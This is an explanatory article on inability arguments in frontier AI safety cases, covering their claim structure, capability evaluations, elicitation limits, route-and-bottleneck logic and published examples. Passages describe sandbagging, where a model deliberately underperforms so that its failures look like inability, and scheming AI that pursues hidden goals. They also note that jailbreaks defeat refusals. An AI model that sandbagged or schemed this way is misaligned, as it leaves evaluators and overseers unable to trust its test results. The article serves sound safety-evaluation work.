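# Inability arguments in AI safety cases: their logical structure and hidden assumptions

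## What a safety case is and what an inability argument claims

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model cannot cause a particular serious harm, even with every safeguard removed. Developers rely on such arguments when they decide whether to release a model. If nobody could use the model to mount a damaging cyberattack, no matter what they did to it, the decision does not depend on how well the developer's filters and monitoring work. An inability argument is usually one part of a safety case, a type of document that engineers in other hazardous industries have written for decades.

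*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) The developer has to set an objective, for instance that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer also has to set a scope, which covers who gets access to the system, how long the case holds, and which later changes would require a new one. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise, so a developer who has run no tests and seen no problems has no safety case.

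Safety cases formally began in British nuclear regulation in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, and for some time after in other sectors, assurance mostly meant following design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made anyone examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases spread as the alternative. A safety case needs more than a list of passed tests, because it must also explain why passing them means that the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners consider them effective.

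### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

Authors of safety cases often draw them as diagrams, and one common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use it to set out an inability argument about cyberattacks. The core of their example fits in two lines:

The upper claim is that the model does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure. The lower claim is that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

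A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Decision-makers care about the upper claim, but the only way to check it directly would be to give amateurs the model and have them try to attack a power station. Anyone with the test records can check the lower claim, and those records are the evidence. Evidence can also include expert opinion, case studies or an outside review.

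In CAE, an "argument" is a single step of inference from lower claims or evidence to a higher claim. In the phrase "inability argument", the word has its everyday meaning of a whole chain of reasoning. Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of step, substitution and decomposition. Substitution infers a claim about one thing from a claim about something similar, as in the example above, which goes from a set of test puzzles to attacks on real systems. With decomposition, an author who wants to show that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk might list the main ways an attack could happen and show that the risk from each is acceptable.

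Both kinds of step rest on an assumption, called a side-claim. The substitution assumes that the puzzles and test conditions represent real attacks well enough, and the decomposition assumes that the list of attacks is complete. Side-claims deserve more suspicion than test scores, because the upper claim can be false even when the scores are accurate.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might fail. In the two-line example, one defeater is that a real attacker would connect the model to better hacking tools than the testers did. The author must respond to a written defeater by running more tests, narrowing the claim or acknowledging a remaining doubt, but writing it down does not in itself refute the argument.

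### The robber and the diamond

The term "inability" comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. The paper explains them with an analogy in which the AI system is a robber and causing a catastrophe is stealing a diamond. Each type of argument corresponds to a different reason to be confident that the robber will not steal the diamond.

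In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond would be safe even if it lay unguarded on a table. In a control argument, the robber is a capable adult who could steal the diamond if free but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is capable and free but does not steal, for example because of a firm commitment to the law. In a deference argument, the questioner relies on the head of a security service, whose judgement they have good grounds to trust and who says that the diamond is safe, instead of assessing the robber themselves. The AI counterpart would be a credible AI adviser vouching for another system.

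Clymer and colleagues expect developers to lean on these in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful, starting with inability.

Inability and control are easy to confuse because both concern what the system can bring about, but the claims have to hold under different conditions. An inability claim has to be true of AI systems "even if they were open-sourced and all restrictions were removed", as Clymer and colleagues put it. In the cyber example, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be on a public website, where a stranger could download them, train away the model's reluctance to help with hacking, attach any useful software and rent a lot of computing power. The inability claim holds if a non-expert working with the result would still fall short of an apprentice. If the claim is true only because the developer would notice the misuse and close the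 account, the developer is making a control argument, and a reviewer should ask for evidence about the monitoring.

Clymer and colleagues limit the claim to settings in which the system could realistically end up, so an inability argument does not have to cover every imaginable modification. They also let a developer handle future improvements in tools by watching for them after release and withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous. This works only if the weights are secure, so a developer who takes this route is relying on a safeguard in an argument that was supposed to need none, and should say so.

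Arguments from safeguards, in turn, usually contain some claim of inability, according to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a post by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that co-wrote the cyber template. For example, filters against malicious users are enough only if the model is not capable enough to do harm on its own initiative.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but a refusal does not show that a model is unable to do what was asked. Buhl and colleagues class refusal as a weak safeguard because users have found it easy to get around with jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its training).

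The distinction between unwillingness and inability matters most when interpreting a test score. Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same fifty vulnerability-discovery tasks. One declines every task, the other tries them all and fails, and both score zero. Only the second model's score is evidence of inability, because the first model refused the tasks and might score much higher after a jailbreak or further training. A model might also appear to try while deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case the transcripts contain no refusals to alert the evaluator, and unwillingness looks the same as inability.

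Inability and refusal get mixed up in the research literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and builds a taxonomy of the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases. Its category of capability-limited claims covers limits that a developer imposes from outside, such as cutting off network access, and limits intrinsic to the model, which it describes as inability or refusal behaviour. Its sample wording for an argument from intrinsic limits first states that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", then that safety training makes the system refuse disallowed requests across the tested scenarios.

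The second statement does not support the first. A person modifying the model would remove its refusal training, among other things, and "tested scenarios" is far narrower than "regardless of how". Lee and colleagues group limits by whether they sit inside the model or around it, and they say that their categories overlap. But in the terms of Clymer and colleagues, the heading "capability-limited" covers control (no network access), inability (the model lacks the knowledge) and trustworthiness (the model refuses). Someone who uses the taxonomy as a template could write a case that claims inability but supplies evidence only of good behaviour. A reviewer can catch this by asking whether the claim would still be true if the refusals were gone.

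OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on catastrophic risk, had a way to separate a model's capabilities from the effect of its safeguards. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company planned to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities (train them further on the dangerous task) and then test versions with and without mitigations. Scores without mitigations are evidence about what the model can do, and the gap between the two sets of scores is evidence about the safeguards.

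### Capability evaluations, thresholds and the argument nobody writes down

The main evidence for inability comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can perform tasks that matter for some serious harm. In the design process Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer names an unacceptable outcome, works out a strategy by which the model or its users might cause it, and then looks for a proxy task, a safe and gradable stand-in for the strategy. In one of their examples, the outcome is that an AI system steals the weights of a more powerful model, the strategy is to break into the laboratory's servers over the network, and the proxy task is to find flaws in a login system, given a list of relevant information.

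A developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but to show that the model lacks the capability, the developer has to rule out that the test failed to bring it out. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the model to fail even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations of the task. Developers have accepted the need for such thorough testing, at least on paper. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they provide for evaluations meant to elicit a model's full capabilities.

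Developers compare a model's scores with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they consider a model too risky to release without extra safeguards. According to the survey of current rules in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define such thresholds in their safety frameworks, and crossing one triggers stronger security and deployment controls. A safety framework is a policy for a whole company, while a safety case concerns a single system. According to Buhl and colleagues, if a safety case relies on a model having stayed below a framework's thresholds, its author must also show that the thresholds are in the right place.

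When a developer announces that it is releasing a new model because the model did not reach the cyber threshold, it is making an inability argument with most of the steps missing. The full argument would need side-claims that the test tasks track real attacks, that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could, that a model below the threshold cannot do serious harm, and that all this will stay true for as long as the model is in use. The developer may have good grounds for each side-claim, but a reader cannot tell from the announcement.

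According to Goemans and colleagues, developers in 2024 largely relied on inability arguments, implicit or explicit, to give assurance about their systems. Buhl and colleagues thought that system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, arguably already contained such arguments. The AI Security Institute described inability as the implicit argument whenever someone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. It also warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results get closer to the threshold, because small errors in the tests or in where the threshold is set then start to matter.

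In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. An outside team spent about four person-months reviewing the argument and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers praised the argument's clarity but found that it never defined "severe harm", left out side-claims that its steps needed, and left defeaters unresolved. They could point to each gap because Google DeepMind had written the steps down. A bare statement that the model was below a threshold would have given them much less to examine.

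### How the idea developed

The literature on AI inability arguments is young. Clymer and colleagues published their four types of argument in March 2024. That October, Buhl and colleagues described what a safety case for a frontier model would contain and how companies and regulators might use one, and predicted that early cases would rest on inability. Goemans and colleagues followed in November with a template, a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research organisation) and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. It was the first of these three works to develop a single inability argument in detail, from a top-level claim to test results. Goemans and colleagues called it a proof of concept and said that some of its claims could prove false.

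Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety case field, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. For instance, the cyber template supports one claim about novel kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model by reporting that tests found nothing wrong, whereas a conventional safety case is developed alongside the system, from the first design decisions to decommissioning. They observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case.

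This is a serious criticism of inability arguments, and developers can answer it only in part. As Lee and colleagues stress, developers do not specify a model's capabilities in advance but discover them after training, so much of the evidence will always have to come from tests on the finished model. But earlier decisions can also count as evidence. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training methods that would limit what a model can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer who had kept the relevant material out of the training data could give a reason to expect the model to lack the capability, as well as a record of the tests it failed.

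## Deciding whether an inability argument is the right one to make

Before writing a safety case, a developer has to choose what kind of argument to make. In the cyber example, the developer could argue that the model is too weak to bring an amateur up to an apprentice's level, that monitoring would catch the amateur in time, or that the model would reliably decline to help. The first of these, an inability argument, mostly deserves its reputation as the easiest to make when the model is nowhere near dangerous, but much less so when the model is closer to being dangerous.

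### Why inability looks easiest

Part of the appeal is that companies already run dangerous capability evaluations for their safety frameworks.

Developers also seem to have less to prove with an inability argument. Under the sample wording for a control argument in the taxonomy by Lee and colleagues, the system can cause serious harm, so the argument also needs the claims that nobody will modify the system to get around its restrictions and that nobody will steal its weights. An inability claim already covers the modified and stolen versions. The model's motives also seem not to matter, since a model that cannot find vulnerabilities is no use to an attacker, however readily it complies.

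Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because they considered it the "simplest and best understood" of the available arguments. Buhl and colleagues were more cautious. They called inability arguments "relatively well-established" and thought developers could already make reasonable ones in 2024, but they listed open questions, such as how to allow for improvements made after release and how to account for defensive uses of a dangerous skill. They judged inability arguments partly by comparison with the other types, which developers had no well-established methods for supporting and would need only when the stakes were higher.

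Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that an inability argument holds only if the list of dangerous capabilities is complete, the tests cover all of them, the tasks are realistic, and the testers get close to the model's best performance. They expected these conditions to become harder to meet as systems take on more complex tasks and become able to underperform on purpose. "Simplest" is a fair description of the argument's form, but its assumptions can still be hard to justify.

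Some harms also have no ready-made test. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants. A developer would have to run controlled studies of how often the model's attempts succeed and compare the results with those of human manipulators. The alternative is to show that the model lacks a skill thought to be necessary for manipulation, but the argument then also assumes that the skill is necessary.

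Even where automated tests are possible, someone has to work out what they should measure. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling", partly because capability thresholds can be quite abstract.

### How Clymer and colleagues rate the argument

Clymer and colleagues describe sixteen safety arguments and rate each on three scales. The inability argument from dangerous capability evaluations gets these ratings:

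| Scale | Rating | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Strong in the heading, moderate to strong in the text | Strong: a leading AI company could do the work within a year, without fundamental research advances. Moderate: the argument still needs research advances, of a kind that arrive incrementally. |
| Maximum strength | Strong | The argument could bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level without help from other arguments. |
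| Scalability | Weak | The argument does not extend to systems that automate at least half of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in one or more of the ten largest economies. |

The hesitation over practicality is about interpreting the tests. Developers can build and run them without further research, but Clymer and colleagues think it could take significant research to characterise the assumptions behind them, especially the assumption that fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do. A developer could therefore finish all the tests and still be unsure how much a model's failure proves.

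"Strong" is the highest rating an inability argument can earn, and it depends on the model being far from the dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In general, though, they find it difficult to rule out that better tools will make a system dangerous after its release. An inability argument for a model much closer to the threshold than GPT-2 may not earn the "strong" rating.

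Scalability is rated weak because useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A system that could do half of an economy's cognitive work could probably also earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running, which is one of the capabilities the tests cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises the same problem about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the abilities that the model lacks according to the safety case, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. The reviewers want such a case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

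### Why a failure proves less than a success

A test can show that a model is able to exploit a software flaw, but a model that fails the test may only have had poor instructions or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance.

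Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An inability argument based on the 5% would have been badly wrong, even though the testers recorded the score correctly.

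When a test fails to reveal an ability, that is evidence of inability to the extent that the test would have revealed the ability if it were there. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) quotes Carl Sagan's line "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in discussing what it means when a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) finds nothing. That line goes too far if taken literally.

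Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain hacking ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If the test reveals the ability nine times out of ten when it is present, a failure lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 9%. If the test reveals it only half the time, the estimate falls to about 33%. Repeating the weaker test a hundred times will not help if the model fails for the same reason each time, for instance because it has no debugger. No number of failures can therefore establish an inability without a reason to think that the tests would have found the ability.

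Training the model on the task can provide part of that reason. If a model still fails after fine-tuning on human demonstrations, Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least with the strategies in the demonstrations.

For misuse, the author can also make a weaker claim. Barnett and Thiergart note that only the capabilities humans can bring out matter here, so testers have to do better than the attackers but do not have to find the model's limit. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a nation-state. This helps in the cyber example, where the attacker is a technical non-expert, although a non-expert can still download scaffolding that an expert has published. The weaker claim is not enough for harms that an AI system might cause on its own, because a misaligned system might use abilities that its testers never discovered.

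Occasionally an inability argument doesn't need to rely on failed tests. Balesni and colleagues point out that anyone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio. They call this example trivial, and nobody understands current models well enough to rule out hacking skill in the same way. They add that arguments from missing tools or access become harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because such a system might obtain the tools itself.

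### Far from the threshold and close to it

Imagine that cybersecurity apprentices solve 60% of the tasks in a test suite. One model solves none of the tasks and also fails much easier versions. A second model solves 50%.

For the first model to be dangerous, the tests would have to greatly understate its ability. The author can admit to imperfect scaffolding and somewhat unrealistic tasks, because correcting for these would still leave the model far below an apprentice. For the second model, any of several ordinary errors could overturn the conclusion. Better scaffolding might add ten points, or the apprentices who set the baseline might have been unusually good.

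Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model which narrowly fails at each component of a dangerous task might acquire the missing skills from information in its prompt. Its failures would make it look safe even though an attacker with the right documents could get it to complete the task.

But a low score does not always mean the model is far from having the capability. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 5%, and better scaffolding alone closed the gap. One missing tool can block a model at the same step of every task, so failure on easier tasks is better evidence than a low score on hard ones. A developer should roughly estimate that distance before choosing an argument. A developer with a model like the second one could spend months improving its tests without settling the question, and would probably do better to start work on safeguards.

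### How independent the argument really is

In practice, inability arguments often depend on the things they appear to do without.

An inability argument still depends on weight security if it relies on testers having better access to the model than attackers. Testers may work with a version that has had no safety training, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Attackers then have roughly the same access, and some may put in more effort than the testers did. Once the weights are published, the developer also can't withdraw the model, so Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight about future risks.

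The cyber inability template relies on safeguards in one place. It divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which testers can list and test for, and novel attacks, which they may not be able to foresee. For novel attacks, the template requires evidence that the developer monitors how people use the model, will revise the safety case if a new risk appears, and can respond effectively. Monitoring and response are control measures, even though the template as a whole is an inability argument.

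The model's motives matter too, once a model is capable of sandbagging, because its failures count as evidence only if it was trying.

Balesni and colleagues describe control arguments as "a form of inability arguments", since they are arguments that the system cannot cause the harm with the safeguards in place. A developer who switches to a control argument must therefore still assume that the threat modelling has found every unacceptable outcome, that the tests are good proxies for the ways those outcomes could come about, and that the testers have brought out the model's full capabilities. In the cyber case, if the threat modelling has missed a kind of attack, the filters may well miss it too. If the testers used poor scaffolding, they tested the safeguards against a weaker opponent than the safeguards will face.

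Control arguments also depend on assumptions. The red team has to be better at defeating the safeguards than the AI system is, and it needs an incentive to report serious flaws even when they delay a release. The safeguards have to stay effective over time, and the weights have to stay secure. Switching to control makes sense when the model is too capable for an inability argument, but it does not fix weak threat modelling or poor tests.

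Balesni and colleagues say this about control. Arguments from a model's good behaviour instead need evidence that the model behaves well across varied situations and is not merely pretending during tests. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought such arguments could support a safety case but could not be its main basis.

A developer can also combine an inability argument with control. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case for "RobotCorp" that includes an argument from inability to scheme. That argument was limited because it did not list the hazards first and then argue about each, as safety engineers normally do. The complete case made up for this by going through the ways harm could occur and adding controls.

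### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for resting on tests of finished models, and they would object to treating inability as a convenient option at the end of development. In their field, developers first identify hazards and try to eliminate them, then reduce the risk from any that remain, and someone takes responsibility for accepting what is left. The safety argument is based on that work. Without it, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. Inability arguments are especially prone to this because the easiest way to write one is to relabel test results that the company already has.

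Still, the engineers' preferred first step, eliminating the hazard, would often mean making the model unable to cause the harm. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can fully eliminate chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge from a model, given the scale of the training data. In their example, the developer then trains the model to behave safely and adds guardrails. These precautions may be sensible, but they don't support a claim that the model lacks the capability.

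### When the argument is available

Some harms require no special ability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* mentions healthcare systems that are dangerous because they are not capable enough, and an inability argument cannot show that such systems are safe. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone intending harm.

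A developer who has concluded that a model reached the capability threshold also has no inability argument left for that harm. In other cases, the argument is available if the author can answer yes to these questions:

- Does the harm depend on an ability that a test could show to be missing?
- Do suitable tests exist, or can the developer build and run them before the release decision?
- Does the model fail easier versions of the tasks as well as the full ones?
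- Under the planned form of release, did the testers have at least the access, tools and skill that the attackers will have?
- Is there evidence that the model was trying?
- Would the claim still hold if the developer stopped monitoring the model and could not withdraw it?

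## Writing the argument out, from the top claim to the test result

After choosing an inability argument, an author has to write down exactly what the model cannot do. In the cyber example, the upper claim is that the model does not raise a technical non-expert to an apprentice's level. This leaves open whether the non-expert is average or the most gifted, whether the model is as released or has had a month of extra training, and whether the claim covers this year or the next ten years.

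### The claim in full

With nothing left open, an inability claim about misuse has this form:

> The model raises an actor's chance of success over the baseline by no more than a stated amount, for every actor in a stated class, every route to the harm, every way of using or modifying the model within a stated budget, and every date in a stated window.

A route is one particular sequence of steps that leads to the harm, and the baseline is what the actor could achieve without the model. Let P(a, r, m, t) be the chance that actor a succeeds by route r when using the model in way m on date t, and let B(a, r) be the same actor's chance by that route without the model. The claim is that for all a, r, m and t,

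P(a, r, m, t) − B(a, r) ≤ d,

where d is the largest increase the author considers acceptable.

In the cyber example, the class is technical non-experts, whom Goemans and colleagues imagine spending up to $1,000 and several weeks on an attack. An author might add a window of one year from release and set d at one percentage point. Both figures are illustrative, because the template contains neither a window nor a numerical limit. It defines uplift as raising an actor to the equivalent of a higher tier, so a model that took a non-expert nine-tenths of the way to apprentice would provide no uplift. A limit on the chance of success would account for that help, but Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. An author who keeps to tiers should state that help short of the next tier does not count.

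Nobody can test every non-expert, route, modification and date. The author tests some cases and argues that the untested ones are no worse, which takes a separate premise for each "every":

- Actors: nobody in the class would do better with the model than the test participants did, or the AI agents that stood in for them.
- Routes: the author has listed every route, or any unlisted route is at least as hard as one that the tests have ruled out.
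- Uses and modifications: the testers got at least as much out of the model as anyone could within the budget.
- Dates: nothing will happen before the end of the window to make the test results out of date.

The author also needs to have estimated the baseline correctly, and to have set d low enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Sometimes testing one extreme case is enough to cover the others. Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the "easiest" threat models, which involve the least sophisticated abilities, because a model too weak for these is unlikely to enable anything more demanding. This is reasonable if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. But a model with uneven skills could fail at an easy threat model and still help with a harder one, so whoever writes the safety case also has to defend the ordering.

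The claim specifies a budget so that it can be proved. The sample wording by Lee and colleagues sets no budget and covers a system however anyone modifies or uses it. Taken literally, the wording is false of almost any model, because someone with enough data and computing power could retrain a weak model into a strong one.

To set the dates, Clymer and colleagues use a "deployment window", the period during which the system operates in its stated setting. Extending the window requires a new assessment. Under their definition, an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe occurs and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. This definition includes a comparison with the baseline, but it differs from a limit on uplift when the baseline is high. If a model raised a group's chance of success from 60% to 90%, the catastrophe would already have been likely without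 the model, so the model would not have caused it under this definition. A limit on uplift would still count the 30-point increase.

If a developer leaves parts of the claim undefined, reviewers have to define them. The outside team that examined Google DeepMind's scheming case could not tell whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant the laboratory or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the team also had to supply its own definition of severe harm to proceed. It chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A developer with a different definition in mind could reasonably reject the findings.

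### Routes, steps and bottlenecks

To cause harm by a particular route, an actor has to complete every step on it. Harm is therefore possible if there is at least one route on which the actor, with the model's help, can do every step. In logical notation, ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every":

Harm is possible: ∃ route, ∀ step on that route, the actor can do the step.

Inability is the negation of this:

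Inability: ∀ route, ∃ step on that route, the actor cannot do the step.

So an attacker needs one complete route, while the author needs one blocked step on every route. Suppose that a non-expert wants to interrupt a water company's service, and that these are the only three routes:

| Route | Steps, and whether the non-expert can do them with the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw | Find a flaw nobody has reported (no); exploit it (yes); interrupt the service (yes) | Closed |
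| Stolen password | Trick an employee into revealing a password (yes); get from the office network to the control system (no); interrupt the service (yes) | Closed |
| Bought access | Buy access to the control system from a criminal (yes); interrupt the service (yes) | Open |

A required step that the actor cannot complete is a bottleneck, and one bottleneck is enough to close a route. The first route is therefore closed even if the model helps a lot with two of its three steps. But an author who had listed only the first two routes would draw a false conclusion from accurate test results, because the third route is open, however many others are closed.

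All three routes end with interrupting the service. If the non-expert could not carry out that step, all three would fail, as would any unlisted route that ended the same way. An argument based on a shared bottleneck can therefore hold even if the list of routes is incomplete. However, the claim that every route goes through this step also covers routes nobody has thought of, so the author needs a reason for it that does not come from the list. For example, a non-expert who could hire a specialist for the last step would have a way around the bottleneck.

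Google DeepMind's argument depends on shared bottlenecks. It claims that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in) to cause severe harm, so showing that the model lacks either would be enough. The reviewers looked for severe harm that required no stealth and found the CrowdStrike outage and the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty code in August 2012, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming AI could do the same on purpose, but they undermine the premise that causing severe harm under ordinary oversight requires exceptional stealth. The RobotCorp safety case has a similar inability branch, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI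 Safety Decisions* lists the defeater that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. The paper says that any future version is expected to omit the whole branch.

In a misuse case, "can" in the logical form refers to what the person and the model can do together. If a person can do every step of an attack except the second, a model that can do only the second step makes the attack possible, even though it would fail at the complete attack alone. Likewise, an attacker can combine two fine-tuned copies of a model that are good at different steps, neither of which could complete the attack alone. The safest bottleneck is a step that the attacker cannot complete with any modification the budget allows.

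"Cannot" also has to mean "cannot within the budget". If a model succeeds at a step in 1% of independent attempts, someone whose budget allows a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance of completing a step is at most 1% with everything the budget allows, the chance of completing the whole route is also at most 1%, however easy the other steps are. This bound connects the argument's logical form to the limit d.

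Balesni and colleagues use the same structure for scheming. They write the probability that an AI causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming as a product of three factors: the probability that it can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability that it causes the outcome if it schemes. No factor can exceed 1, so one very small factor makes the product small. An author can argue that the system cannot scheme, or that it could not cause the outcome even if it schemed.

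The argument that the system cannot scheme also needs the assumption that this kind of harm does not occur without scheming. Balesni and colleagues give a possible exception, in which someone fine-tunes a model to insert security flaws into critical software. The model would carry out a plan it could not have devised itself.

Some routes may be open even without the model. If a non-expert can buy access and interrupt the service unaided, the model adds nothing on that route, and the uplift claim can hold even though the harm is possible. To support an uplift claim, the author has to find a bottleneck on every route that is closed at baseline and show that the model does not make the open routes much more likely to succeed.

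### Decomposition and substitution

A written safety case gets from its top claim to test results mainly by decomposition and substitution. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands part of the cyber template with invented details to show why each kind of step needs a side-claim.

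Barrett and colleagues' example of decomposition starts from the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline. Three lower claims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency protocol. All three could be true and the total could still exceed seven days, for example if the finished safety case waited over a weekend before anyone acted on it. The side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay closes this gap. Once the author adds it, the author only has to join the lower claims with "and", then apply a rule of the form "if all of these hold, so does the upper claim". Barrett and colleagues recommend using only these two moves for the deductive steps, because they are hard to get wrong.

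A definition broken into parts, like a list of threats, needs a side-claim that nothing is missing. The RobotCorp case splits situational awareness into three components and records an "assumption of sufficiency" that the three completely define it for the purposes of the case. The assumption may still be false, but recording it gives a reviewer who can think of a fourth component a specific claim to challenge.

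Substitution, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, converts a measured claim into a useful one. In their example, the measured claim is that no new type of attack in the past caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection. The useful claim is that a new type of attack carried out with AI would not do so either. The side-claim has to justify using the past as a guide, and a reviewer could reasonably doubt that justification because AI might let an attack spread faster than any earlier one.

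### The cyber template level by level

Goemans and colleagues arrange their claims in a tree and number them by level, so C3.1 is the first claim on level 3. They mark most side-claims with an "x".

- Level 0, objective: the AI system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk.
- Level 1, risk domains: the objective breaks down into claims about cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and so on. The template develops only the cyber claim.
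- Level 2, types of attack: cyber risk breaks down into conventional and novel attacks. The claim about novel attacks rests on monitoring and response, and the tree continues below the conventional ones.
- Level 3, threat models: conventional attacks break down into combinations of an actor, a type of attack and a target. The template follows the technical non-expert who looks for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure and exploits them.
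- Level 4, proxy tasks: claims about scores on two suites of exercises, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, replace the claim about real attacks.
- Level 5, adequacy of the tasks: this branch supports the substitution on level 4. It claims that the tasks are good indicators of real ability and that the score thresholds separate one tier of actor from the next.
- Level 6, evaluation setups: the author chooses ways to measure performance, such as fully automated runs, automated runs with human help, or experiments in which people work with the model.
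- Level 7, results: for each setup, a claim about the recorded score replaces the claim about what the model can do. The test records support it directly.
- Level 8, adequacy of elicitation: this branch supports the substitution on level 7. It claims that the testers made enough effort and that the model was not sandbagging. (The paper's text labels this level 7 as well, but its diagram numbers the claims from C8.1.)

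The tree therefore has a main line from the objective down to the scores, and two branches, on levels 5 and 8, that justify trusting the scores. A developer that publishes only its test results has published part of level 7.

Level 4 is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters because attackers have more than one route. According to Goemans and colleagues, the tasks are adequate if failing to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the threat model is of no concern. This could mean that the model has to stay below the threshold in both suites, or that staying below it in one is enough. One would be enough if every attack required the non-expert to discover a new flaw and then exploit it, because failing at either step would stop the attack. But attackers can also use flaws that others have published. A model that was poor at discovery but good at exploitation would leave that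 route open, so the author should require the model to stay below the threshold in both suites or explain why published flaws do not matter.

### What the template leaves unsupported

Goemans and colleagues leave three of the side-claims as assumptions without evidence, and they say so.

C2.x is the claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover all the cyberattacks that matter. The paper calls this logically true because the two are opposites, but its definitions do not quite make them so. It defines conventional attacks as those using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as those using speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. An attack that researchers have described but nobody has carried out fits neither definition. The safety case author can fix this by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional,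 but must then check that the monitoring would catch the additional cases.

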